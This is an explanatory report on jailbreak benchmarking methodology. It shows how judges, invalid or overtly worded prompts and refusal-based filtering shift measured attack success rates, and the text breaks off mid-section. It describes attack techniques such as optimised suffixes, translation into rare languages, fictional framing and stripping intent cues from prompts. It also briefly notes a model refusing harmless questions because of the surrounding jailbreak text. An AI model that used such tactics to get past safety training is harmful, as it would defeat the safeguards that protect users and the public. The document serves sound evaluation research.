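# How the choice of test prompts changes measured jailbreak success rates

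## What a jailbreak success rate estimates

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers of public chatbots train the model on a vast body of writing, then train it further on examples and human preferences to make its replies useful and safe. Part of this later training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a racist tweet. Most models reply that they cannot help, which is called a refusal.

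A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to comply anyway. The attacker usually starts from a plain harmful request, the base prompt, and rewords it, translates it, wraps it in a story or adds a string of characters to it. To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers run it on a list of base prompts and have a judge mark each one as a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple search for refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

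ASR = (base prompts on which the judge marks a success) ÷ (base prompts in the list).

An ASR is hard to interpret without the baseline compliance rate, which researchers get by sending the base prompts with no attack and doing the same calculation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to the request, on 200 short harmful requests. The ASR was 90.5% for Zephyr 7B and 34.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, complied with 83% of the requests without an attack, while Llama 2 complied with none. GCG therefore raised compliance by only 7.5 percentage points on Zephyr, compared with 34.5 on Llama 2, even though Zephyr had the higher ASR.

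### The main public prompt sets

Many researchers take their base prompts from a few public sets. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both GCG and AdvBench, the oldest of the sets below. Four more followed in 2024: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, and the sets from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

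| Set | Base prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 in the original paper; later papers count 520 | A language model without safety training wrote them, imitating examples from 50 that the authors supplied |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text only | The authors wrote them from a summary of four companies' usage policies; 200 follow the pattern of AdvBench and TDC 2023 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC 2023 and HarmBench |
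| StrongREJECT | 313 | 221 new, 35 from the DAN collection, 25 from AdvBench, 32 from five other sources |
| SORRY-Bench | 440, ten in each of 44 categories | The authors pooled ten earlier sets, rewrote prompts and added new ones; 26 are identical to earlier prompts |

(TDC 2023 is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with a track for attacks on language models. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a collection of 390 forbidden questions from a study of jailbreaks in circulation.)

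A paper that reports a result "on HarmBench" may have used 510, 410, 400, 320 or 200 prompts, and these sets also differ in their mix of requests. The full set of 510 has 200 standard behaviours, 100 contextual ones that come with a passage of background text, 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 110 that include an image. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for developing attacks and kept 410 for the final test. Without the image behaviours, the total is 400, with 80 for development and 320 for the test.

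All four later sets draw on AdvBench. HarmBench is patterned on it, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT include prompts from it, and SORRY-Bench's categories are partly based on it. When an attack does well on AdvBench and again on JailbreakBench, the second result is therefore partly a repeat of the first. Few SORRY-Bench prompts exactly match those in earlier sets, though some are altered versions of them.

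### From a rate to the quantity behind it

Suppose a team tests a new jailbreak and an older one on the same model and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years.

The comparison of 65% with 40% is complete as a description of the patients in the trial. But doctors want to know about patients outside the trial, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call the population figure the estimand. Saying that the new treatment is better takes a further step, because side effects and cost also count. Claiming that one jailbreak is stronger than another, or that one model is safer, involves the same two steps. Both are easy to miss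 in jailbreak papers because the population is often left unstated.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that researchers state it by writing down a threat model with three parts. The success criteria fix exactly which responses would count as a success if an ideal adjudicator looked at them. The distribution over requests fixes which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets. The conditions cover the rest: what access the attacker has, how the model generates its text, how many tries the attacker may make. With all three in place, the estimand is a definite number, α:

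α = the probability that the attack succeeds, by the stated criteria and under the stated conditions, on a request drawn at random from the stated distribution.

The experiment uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of base prompts in place of the distribution, and the result is the ASR.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a meaningful comparison of two rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are comparable. A drug trial would lack it if it compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Jailbreak papers make similar comparisons, for instance when one rate counts a prompt as broken if any of 392 responses succeeds and the other is based on a single response. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. An inaccurate judge can undermine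 it, and so can a poorly chosen prompt list, since some published "harmful" prompts contain no request that any policy forbids.

Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 4.6 percentage points, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. Their formula, 1.64 × √(0.25/313), assumes the prompts are a random draw from the population of interest, so the margin covers only random sampling error. If the list over-represents requests on which attacks work well, the estimate will be too high, and using ten times as many prompts with the same bias will narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

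The medical analogy is imperfect because a health service could in principle list every patient with a given disease, but no one keeps a register of harmful requests. The weights are also partly a value judgement, such as whether a request for a fake product review should count as much as a request for a bomb recipe. Each public set implies some weighting. All 44 categories count equally in SORRY-Bench, while requests for copyrighted material make up a quarter of the text part of HarmBench. None of the five sets is a random sample from a defined population, so readers have to infer what an ASR estimates from the prompts in the set.

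Much testing doesn't need this framework. As Chouldechova and colleagues say, testers often want to know whether a system can fail at all, and one convincing failure is enough to show that. Problems arise when people count failures and compare the counts.

### How far the judge can move the number

The same prompts can produce very different success rates depending on how responses are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with the same 50 AdvBench prompts. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Of the 150 pairs of prompt and model, a search for refusal phrases counted 144 (96.0%) as successes for this attack, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring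 instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase search and last under the StrongREJECT instructions.

The gap arises partly because a response can contain neither a refusal nor any help. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The procedures also differed in how they picked the response to score. The phrase search counted a success if any of the translated attempts passed, while the classifier scored only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model. No judge is consistently stricter than the others. For an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no successes and the StrongREJECT procedure counted 56 of 150.

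Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided the problem of response selection by giving eight judges the same outputs. They ran GCG with 520 AdvBench prompts on Llama 2 and on Llama 3, and one of the authors labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. The success rate according to the human labels was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, a spread that is small in absolute terms but large enough to change which model appeared weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave a higher rate for Llama 2 (4.4%) than for Llama 3 (1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave a higher rate for Llama 3 (7.7%) than for Llama 2 (3.5%). The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labeller had not counted as successes, and 32 of those contained refusal phrases.

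Large differences between attacks were more consistent across judges. All eight judges scored a second attack, which tampers with the model's internal workings, at least 58 points above GCG. A gap that large probably does not depend on the choice of judge, though a gap of three points may well.

Some of the disagreement comes from error and some from unstated success criteria. Wan and colleagues also checked how 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, defined harm. Five papers developed their own definition, 23 gave none, and most of the others used one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

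Criteria can also differ for good reasons. Mazeika and colleagues want to separate a model's willingness from its skill, so they count a clear attempt at a harmful program as a success even if the code has errors. Souly and colleagues want to know whether the attacker gets useful help, so they give a vague or incoherent answer a score of zero. They compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrase search scored responses 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for the HarmBench classifier, and its ranking of the attacks was negatively correlated with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39). Souly and colleagues say much of this happens because the attacks that best overcome refusals also tend to make the model's answers worse.

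The arithmetic of judge error is simple. Let TPR be the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR the share of true failures that it also marks as successes. Then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for a single response per prompt,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They give an example in which two models are equally safe, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore does not rule out this problem. As a real case, they cite an earlier report that two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

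### How far the choice of prompts can move it

Here the attack, the model and the judge are fixed, and only the list of test prompts varies. The list comes from a pool of N candidate prompts. Each prompt i has a success probability p_i, the chance that the attack succeeds on it, and an inclusion probability π_i, the chance that it ends up in the test set. Writing, filtering, merging duplicates and drawing a subset all change the π_i, and a prompt that a filter always removes has π_i = 0.

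The figure of interest is mean(p), the average success probability over the whole pool. The test set delivers a weighted average instead, in which each prompt counts in proportion to its chance of selection:

expected rate in the selected set ≈ Σ π_i p_i ÷ Σ π_i.

(This is exact if the number of selected prompts is fixed in advance, and a good approximation for large sets otherwise.) The covariance of π and p over the pool is, by definition,

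Cov(π, p) = (1/N) Σ π_i p_i − mean(π) × mean(p).

Solve this for Σ π_i p_i, put the result into the weighted average and use Σ π_i = N × mean(π). What remains is

expected rate in the selected set − mean(p) ≈ Cov(π, p) ÷ mean(π).

The right-hand side is the selection bias. It is positive if prompts that are easy to attack are more likely to be included, and negative if they are less likely to be. If selection is unrelated to success probability, the covariance and the bias are both zero, even if the selection is uneven in other ways.

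A pool of four prompts is enough to check this. Two are hard to attack and two are easier, and the pool's average success rate is 0.40. The table's last three columns give each prompt's inclusion probability under three ways of choosing two of the four.

| Prompt | Success probability | Equal chances | Favour short prompts | Favour easy targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
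| B (long) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C (short) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D (long) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected rate | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Favouring short prompts four to one does not bias the measured success rate, because length here is unrelated to success. Favouring easy targets by the same ratio raises the measured rate by 12 percentage points. The identity gives the same answer, because the covariance is 0.06 and the mean inclusion probability is 0.5, and 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12.

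Even when every prompt has an equal chance of being chosen, the sample can be unrepresentative. One time in six, the two chosen prompts are A and B, which average 0.2. This sampling error shrinks as the list grows, but the 12-point difference does not.

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for every prompt, judge error multiplies the selection bias by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the 12-point selection bias becomes 7.2 points. The same factor also shrinks every real difference between attacks, so the bias is just as large relative to those differences.

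Each p_i is specific to one attack on one model, so the same list of prompts can be biased against one model and in favour of another. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 34.5% of the standard behaviours and 58.0% of the contextual ones, while against Vicuna 7B it succeeded on 90.0% and 80.0%, under the same judge. Adding more contextual prompts to the list would make Llama 2 look less safe and Vicuna look safer, although neither model would have changed.

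## How harmful requests are written, and which ones do not test what they claim

The selection formula at the end of the last section assumes that every candidate prompt belongs to the target population. Prompt writers can break that assumption before any filtering or sampling starts. Exam designers say a test has content validity if its questions represent the subject it claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreak tests, where the subject is requests that a model should not fulfil under its developer's usage policy.

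Badly written prompts can shift the measured success rate in either direction. A safe model will answer a "harmful" prompt that asks for nothing harmful, and the judge may record a success, which makes the model look less safe than it is. Prompts that openly announce a crime make models look safer than they are, because almost every model refuses them, including models that would help with the same crime if the user were more discreet.

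### Prompts that break no rule

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models using a new set of 160 prompts. They merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of violation, with ten prompts for each. Some prompts came from earlier sets, and a language model generated others, which the team screened by hand. Two annotators then checked that every prompt violated its category.

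Even so, the models complied with a large share of the prompts without any attack. Llama 2 complied with 31%, Vicuna with 52%, and the other seven fell in between. In the HarmBench test described earlier, the same version of Llama 2 complied with none of the 200 requests.

Compliance also varied sharply by category. In ten categories the baseline was between 3% (illegal activities) and 34% (risky government decisions). In the other six it was between 78% and 94%. Those six are unauthorised professional practice, well-being infringement, adult content, political activities, impersonation and AI usage disclosure. Averaging the published category figures gives this picture:

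| Categories | Baseline compliance | Average ASR under attack | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with lower baselines | 15% | 46% | +31 points |
| Six with higher baselines | 85% | 67% | −18 points |
| All 16 | 41% | 54% | +13 points |

In the six high-baseline categories, the attacks did worse than simply asking.

Chu and colleagues suggest that human annotators paid less attention to these milder categories during safety training, or that developers gave up some safety for usefulness. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and offer the simpler explanation that many ask for nothing forbidden. For example, prompts in the adult content category ask for tips on using adult dating apps or ask how adult websites charge their subscribers.

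All ten prompts in the political category were compared with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Complying with one prompt, about reaching undecided voters with AI-written messages, would clearly break this rule, and Llama 3 refused it. Seven prompts were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

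Eight of the ten prompts begin with "can you" or "could you", so a model can truthfully say it can help without producing anything. Most give no details of the campaign or its audience, and Llama 3 sometimes asked for them. One prompt doesn't say that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 took it for a marketing campaign. The policy itself is also partly unclear, because it also banned helping with such activities but didn't specify whether general advice counts as help.

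Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit undercuts that finding, but it goes through only ten prompts one by one. Seven of them are borderline, so the valid share could be from one in ten to eight in ten. OpenAI has also revised its policy several times since, so a verdict on a prompt holds only for a particular version of the policy.

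The prompts probably got past two annotators because a question about campaigning does belong under the heading "political activities". It is much easier for a prompt to be about a restricted topic than to ask for something the rule forbids.

The effect on the measured rate is easy to work out. Suppose a share q of the list is invalid, and an attack succeeds at rate r on the invalid prompts and at rate a on the valid ones. Then

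measured ASR = a + q × (r − a).

The same formula applies to baseline compliance. Suppose all six high-baseline categories are invalid, so q = 6/16. The invalid prompts would then raise the average ASR by 8 points (from 46% to 54%) and the baseline by 26 points (from 15% to 41%). This would make the average attack look stronger if a paper reports only the ASR, but weaker if it reports the gain over the baseline.

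High-baseline categories can even reverse the measured effect of jailbreaks on a single model. Over all 160 prompts, Llama 3.1 complied with 39% when asked directly and with 26% on average under attack, as if jailbreaks made it safer. In the ten lower-baseline categories, compliance rose from 11% to 18% under attack, so the attacks helped a little. In the other six, it fell from 85% to 40%. Chu and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 reacts to the recognizable text a jailbreak adds around a question as well as to the question itself. That would explain the fall, but refusing a harmless question because of the added text does not make the model safer.

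Dropping whole categories is a crude correction, because each of the six may hold some valid prompts and the other ten may hold some invalid ones. A high baseline also doesn't prove that a prompt is harmless, since an unsafe model produces one too. To tell whether it is harmless, someone has to read the prompt and compare it with a rule.

### Prompts that are contested or have no answer

It is not obvious which rule to compare a request with when deciding whether it is harmful. Souly and colleagues reviewed the prompt sets available in 2024 before writing StrongREJECT. One of them, MaliciousInstruct, included a request for ideas about marijuana edibles. Edibles are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered the request.

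Developers differ as well, and their models' refusals don't always match their written policies. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with what their models refuse. All three policies restrict personalised financial advice, but only Meta's models consistently refused to give it. All three companies' models refused requests involving cruelty to animals, though only Anthropic's policy covered the topic.

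Benchmark builders have dealt with these differences in two ways. Chu and colleagues took the union of five companies' policies, so their list includes prompts that some of the tested models' developers never prohibited. They acknowledge this and advise readers to pick the results that suit their own use. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues took the intersection, keeping six categories of harm that all five policies they consulted prohibited and that then-current models from eight developers refused. This avoids most disputes about whether a prompt is harmful, but a success rate on StrongREJECT covers only harms that the industry agreed on in 2024.

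Other prompts are plainly harmful in intent but impossible to answer well. Souly and colleagues found a question in the DAN collection about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms listed. A set published with an attack called MasterKey includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model could reveal only if its training data contained it. One AdvBench prompt seems to be based on a misreading of eco-terrorism as terrorising the environment. Huang and colleagues add that some questions are too broad. One about using malware to extract "sensitive information" doesn't specify the malware or the information, so nobody can say what a full answer would contain.

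The effect of an unanswerable prompt depends on the judge. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts a few vague paragraphs as a success, which raises the ASR. A judge that requires specific and useful information will almost never record a success on such a prompt, whatever the attack, so if 10% of a list is unanswerable, no attack can score much above 90%. The same prompts can therefore raise the ASR in one paper and lower it in another that differs only in its judge.

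The writing rules for StrongREJECT address these faults. Each of its 313 prompts had to be distinct from the others, detailed enough for a person to grade the response easily, and simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer. The answer also had to be factually verifiable, and a person with internet access had to be able to write a good one within an hour. This last rule makes grading easier and keeps published responses from spreading dangerous knowledge. But it means the prompts can't be used to test whether a jailbreak that extracts easily found facts would also extract expertise that an attacker could not get elsewhere, which matters more for the most serious harms.

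### How much of GuidedBench's drop comes from its questions

Huang and colleagues carried the criticism further. They reviewed about 18,000 pairs of questions and responses from six public sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. From an initial pool of 1,823 questions they built a set of 200, rewriting most of those they kept. Four rules guided the selection:

- Models must refuse the question when nobody attacks them.
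- It must ask directly, with no translation or invented scenario.
- Its intent must be malicious in substance.
- It must have a clear, answerable structure.

The rule on intent excludes prompts that sound criminal only because of a word like "illegally", which is a common shortcut. Without that word, a question about how to "illegally" clear fingerprints becomes an ordinary question with the same answer, so a model that answers it reveals nothing it would withhold from an honest user. The rule on directness separates the prompt from the attack. If a fictional scenario helps a request get through, it counts as part of the attack and does not belong in the base prompt.

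In an early version of the paper, Huang and colleagues reported that some attacks with claimed success rates above 90% on other benchmarks reached at most 30.2% on theirs. The 30.2% is the average for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, on Llama 2 (16.8%) and Llama 3.1 (43.6%). In the current version, the average is 29.5%.

The fall cannot be attributed to the better questions alone, because the scoring changed too. Each question has a checklist of points, 4.3 on average, that a useful answer should mention or explain. A response's score is the share of points it covers, and the reported "ASR" is the average of these scores. An attack could get 30% by obtaining complete answers to 30% of the questions, or answers to all of them that each cover 30% of the checklist. A conventional yes-or-no judge might give 30% in the first case and 100% in the second.

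Huang and colleagues also scored the attacks on these questions with three other judges, which makes a rough separation possible. The table shows the results for AutoDAN and for SCAV, an attack that alters a model's internal activations.

| Judge, all on GuidedBench questions | SCAV | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| GuidedBench checklist | 27.6% | 30.1% |
| PAIR (from an earlier attack paper) | 52.9% | 30.3% |
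| HarmBench | 80.8% | 68.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 88.2% | 73.1% |

Assuming a starting success rate of 90%, SCAV's rate falls by 62 points on GuidedBench. With StrongREJECT's judge it would have fallen by only 2, so scoring could account for nearly all of the drop. With PAIR's judge, scoring would account for 25 of the 62 points. For AutoDAN, scoring would account for almost none of the 60-point drop with PAIR's judge, but 43 points with StrongREJECT's. The starting rate is itself uncertain, since the earlier papers tested various models and most of them used AdvBench with a search for refusal phrases. That method usually counts more responses as successes than any judge in the table does, which suggests that scoring explains a good deal of the drop. Isolating the effect of the questions would require the opposite swap, in which checklists are written for the old AdvBench prompts and used to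 score the responses to them.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues extended each question to ask explicitly for the points on its checklist. SCAV's checklist score rose from 27.6% to 81.5% and AutoDAN's from 30.1% to 83.8%, but under StrongREJECT's judge SCAV's score rose by only 7 points. So a low checklist score often meant that the question had not asked for everything on the checklist, and not necessarily that the model had held anything back. An open-ended question makes an attack look weak under a demanding checklist and strong under a lenient judge.

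### Prompts that announce their intent

A writer who wants to be sure that a prompt is harmful may add "illegally" or "without getting caught". These words remove any doubt about the user's purpose, but they also give the model an obvious reason to refuse.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted the most frequent words and short phrases in AdvBench and in the standard requests from HarmBench. Phrases such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught" were unusually common. Some of these cues are negative in themselves, like "steal", and others only sound suspicious next to a harmful request, like "step-by-step instructions". Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves like this. That claim is harder to verify than the counts, which anyone can check. They support it with general principles from security research, such as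 that attackers disguise their aims. A sample of messages from people who actually misused a chatbot would be better evidence, because careful attackers surely avoid such language but it is less clear whether impulsive or naive users do.

If models have learned to refuse the phrases more than the harm, a low baseline on these sets is weak evidence of safety. To test this, Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove the cues but keep the malicious aim. They sent both versions to ten models, ranging from the small Qwen2.5 7B to Gemini 3 Pro. They used the two sets they had already studied and added StrongREJECT as a check.

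| Set | Prompts | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, first rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, near-duplicates removed | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT, without its AdvBench prompts | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Rewriting the prompts also changed the order of the models. On HarmBench, GPT-4o complied with 0.5% of the original prompts, the joint lowest rate of the ten models, and with 89% of the rewritten ones, the highest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 8.5% to 70.5%, the joint lowest rate after rewriting. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between compliance on the original and rewritten HarmBench prompts is about −0.1, so a model's rank on one set was practically no help in predicting its rank on the other.

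Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues drive most refusals and that the standard sets overestimate safety. They suspect that developers' internal tests and safety training lean on similar cues, because the rewriting worked on models from many companies. (If so, guard models, the separate classifiers that screen requests, may also look better than they are when developers test them on overt prompts.)

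### What else the rewriting changed

The 84-point rise on AdvBench is too large to be a statistical accident. Judge error cannot explain it either, although using GPT-5.1 both to rewrite the prompts and to judge the responses is a weakness in the setup. On a sample of 100 responses, its safety verdicts matched the majority of three human experts 90% of the time. The success rule was also stricter for the rewritten prompts, where a response had to be practical as well as unsafe. The models gave unsafe answers to most of the rewritten prompts, but it is still unclear whether they did so because the cues were gone.

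The rewriting replaced loaded words with neutral ones and also moved each request from the real world into an invented setting. Fictional framing is a well-known jailbreak, and Golchin and Wetter later use their rewriting as one, repeating it when it fails. Under GuidedBench's rule on directness, none of the rewritten requests could serve as a base prompt. In this report's terms, 3.86% is a baseline compliance rate and 87.54% is an attack success rate, so the second number is not a corrected value of the first.

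With two changes made at once, the experiment fills only two of the four cells that would be needed to tell them apart. For AdvBench they are:

| | Overt wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world setting | 3.86% | not reported |
| Invented setting | not reported | 87.54% |

If neutral wording in a real-world setting gave a 20% success rate, removing the cues would add 16 points and changing the setting would add the other 68. If it gave 80%, the cues would account for 76 points and the setting for 8. The published averages fit both cases equally well. Filling the two empty cells, with the same models and the same success rule throughout, would mostly settle how much each change contributes. The bottom-left cell matters because the two changes may interact. Models may refuse overt phrases even in fiction, in which case neither change would raise the rate much without the other.

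A plain paraphrase by the same language model, keeping both the cues and the setting, would be a useful further control. It would show how much of the rise comes from features that any rewriting changes, such as length and level of detail. GuidedBench's extended questions show that detail alone can move a score by 50 points under some judges.

The harm itself may also have changed, because a reply about an invented world may be less useful to a criminal than a direct answer. Golchin and Wetter anticipated this and had the judge rate whether the details would carry over to reality and serve the original malicious aim. The judge rated nearly all the unsafe responses practical, so this test lowered the mean ASR by less than one point on AdvBench and less than two on HarmBench. The judge again agreed well with the majority of the experts (94%), but pairs of experts agreed only 77% of the time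 on average, which suggests that practicality is hard to judge. A stronger check would give independent raters both versions of a request, without saying which came first, and ask whether a full answer to each would give the same real-world help.

For some requests, the stated intent is part of the harm. A model that refuses the fingerprint question when it includes "illegally" and answers it otherwise is behaving sensibly, so the change should not count as a safety failure. A request to plan a murder, however, is harmful no matter how politely the user words it. A fair test of cues should therefore use only requests whose answers would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave.

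Two easier tests could also help. If cues drive refusals, prompts with many cues should show a larger rise than prompts with few, which researchers could check in the existing data. They could also put alarming words into harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, where any refusal could only be a reaction to the words.

Some independent evidence suggests that wording matters. On Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues found that LAA, their strongest attack overall, never succeeded on the terrorism prompts, while translating the prompts into Zulu succeeded 40% of the time. Across all categories, LAA succeeded 55% of the time and Zulu translation 21%. LAA keeps the original question intact inside a longer prompt, while translation removes its English phrases. Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 may have extra safeguards tied to particular English phrases on such grave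 topics. Translation does not make the request fictional, so fiction plays no part in this result. But the category has only ten prompts, the explanation was proposed after the result was known, and judges disagree most about translation attacks.

If the explanation is right, overt prompts also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack that keeps the original wording has to overcome every cue in it, unlike one that translates or paraphrases the request. A list of overt prompts would therefore favour attacks that disguise the wording, and their lead would shrink on a list of discreetly worded requests.

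How much overt wording matters depends on the target population. Some overt prompts may be realistic in a study of what ordinary users get when they type a harmful request without much thought. But they are a poor sample of what determined attackers would write, so a low baseline success rate on them is weak evidence of safety against those attackers. The rewriting experiment supports this conclusion even without the missing controls, because the same models gave unsafe answers to most requests once the requests were disguised.

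If a list contains both harmless and overt prompts, their errors may cancel. For example, if a model answers 90% of 30 harmless prompts and 4% of 70 overt ones, the baseline is (27 + 2.8) / 100, or about 30%. If the model would also comply with 30% of valid, discreetly worded requests, that baseline is correct even though none of the 100 prompts measures what it should. An attack that gets past the cues will change the rate on the overt prompts but hardly affect the harmless ones. The errors that cancelled in the baseline therefore need not cancel in the ASR.

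## Filtering prompts by how models respond

Comparing every prompt with a written policy is slow, and experts disagree about borderline cases. A quicker way to filter a list is to send the prompts to a model and choose which ones to keep based on its responses. Researchers do this in three main ways, which affect the measured success rate differently.

| What stays | What drops out | Usual effect on the ASR |
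|---|---|---|
| Prompts the tested model refuses | Prompts it answers without an attack | Lower, but the gain over the baseline is larger |
| Prompts a moderation tool flags | Prompts whose wording the tool accepts | Depends on the attack |
| Prompts on which models have failed | Prompts they handled safely | Higher |

### Keeping only the prompts a model refuses

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 prompts without an attack. Under an attack, it still answers those 20, plus half of the 80 it had refused.

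| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on all prompts | 60 ÷ 100 | 0.60 |
| ASR on refused prompts | 40 ÷ 80 | 0.50 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.60 − 0.20 | 0.40 |

The unconditional ASR of 0.60 is the chance that someone using the attack gets an answer, whether or not they needed the attack. The conditional ASR of 0.50 is the chance that the attack succeeds when the model refuses the plain request. The gain of 0.40 is the net increase in the share of all requests that get an answer when the attack is used. All three are correct, but papers often report one of them simply as "attack success rate".

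In general, let b be the baseline compliance rate, s the attack's success rate on prompts the model answers anyway, and c its success rate on prompts the model refuses. Then

ASR on all prompts = b × s + (1 − b) × c,

and filtering changes the ASR by

c − ASR = b × (c − s).

The filter lowers the ASR whenever s is larger than c, as it usually is. But an attack can also spoil answers that the model would have given without it, as jailbreaks apparently did with Llama 3.1 in the milder categories of JailbreakRadar. If the attack in the example preserved only 6 of those 20 answers, the ASR on all prompts would be 0.46, and filtering would raise it to 0.50.

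Filtering never lowers the gain over the baseline. The baseline on the filtered list is zero by construction, so the gain equals the full ASR of 0.50, compared with a gain of 0.40 on the full list. The filter can therefore make an attack look weaker in a paper that reports the ASR and stronger in one that reports the gain.

Refusal filters remove many harmless prompts. In JailbreakRadar, keeping only the prompts that the average model refuses would cut the six high-baseline categories from 38% of the list to about 10%. But the filters also remove dangerous requests that the model wrongly answers. If a model gives a bomb recipe to anyone who asks, the filter would drop that prompt from the test, and the model's score would not reflect this serious failure.

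Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, used this filter on LLaDA, a model that fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. They kept only the AdvBench prompts that the base version refused, which were 93.65% of the total, and used 50 of these in their final runs. They counted any non-harmful output as a refusal, so they also kept prompts that got irrelevant replies.

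The baseline was 6.35%, and c and s differ by at most 1, so the filter could have moved the ASR by at most 6.35 points in either direction. The shift could be far larger for a model like Vicuna, which complied with 52% of the JailbreakRadar prompts.

### A different test for each model

The refusal filter is a bigger problem when a study compares several models and filters the list separately for each. Each model is then tested on its own set of prompts, and the most permissive model is tested on the set with the most obviously harmful requests.

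In the following example, half of 100 prompts are overt and half are discreet. Without a jailbreak, Model A refuses all 100 prompts and Model B refuses only the overt ones.

| | Overt (50) | Discreet (50) | ASR on all prompts | ASR on prompts this model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A under attack | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% (100 prompts) |
| Model B under attack | 30% | 100% | 65% | 30% (50 prompts) |

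Model B is less safe than model A on both kinds of prompt, and it answers half the prompts without any jailbreak. After filtering, it looks safer than model A because the filter has removed all the prompts on which it does worst.

The HarmBench results for GCG show that conditional ASRs for different models may rest on very different sets of prompts. Llama 2 refused all 200 plain requests, so its conditional ASR is the same as its published ASR, 34.5%. Zephyr refused only 17% of them, or about 34 prompts. If GCG succeeded on every prompt Zephyr had answered without an attack, it succeeded on 44% of those 34. If it failed on some of the prompts Zephyr had answered, its conditional ASR could be higher, up to 100%. The 56-point gap between the two models (90.5% against 34.5%) might therefore shrink to 10 points or even widen, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

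Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the prompts that every tested model refuses. In the example, that leaves the 50 overt prompts, on which model A scores 20% and model B 30%, which is the right order. But the list then depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding Zephyr to a HarmBench study would shrink the list to at most 34 prompts. StrongREJECT and GuidedBench checked refusals once, with a fixed group of models, and published the resulting prompt sets. Everyone who uses those sets gets the same prompts, though a model from outside the group may still answer some of them without a jailbreak.

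### Keeping only the prompts a moderation tool flags

Some researchers confirm that their prompts are harmful by using a moderation tool, a separate classifier that scores text for categories such as violence or hate. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *OTTER*, sent all 520 AdvBench prompts to OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the 457 it flagged. They note that the tool now flags many more AdvBench prompts than earlier versions did, so the count depends on the version used.

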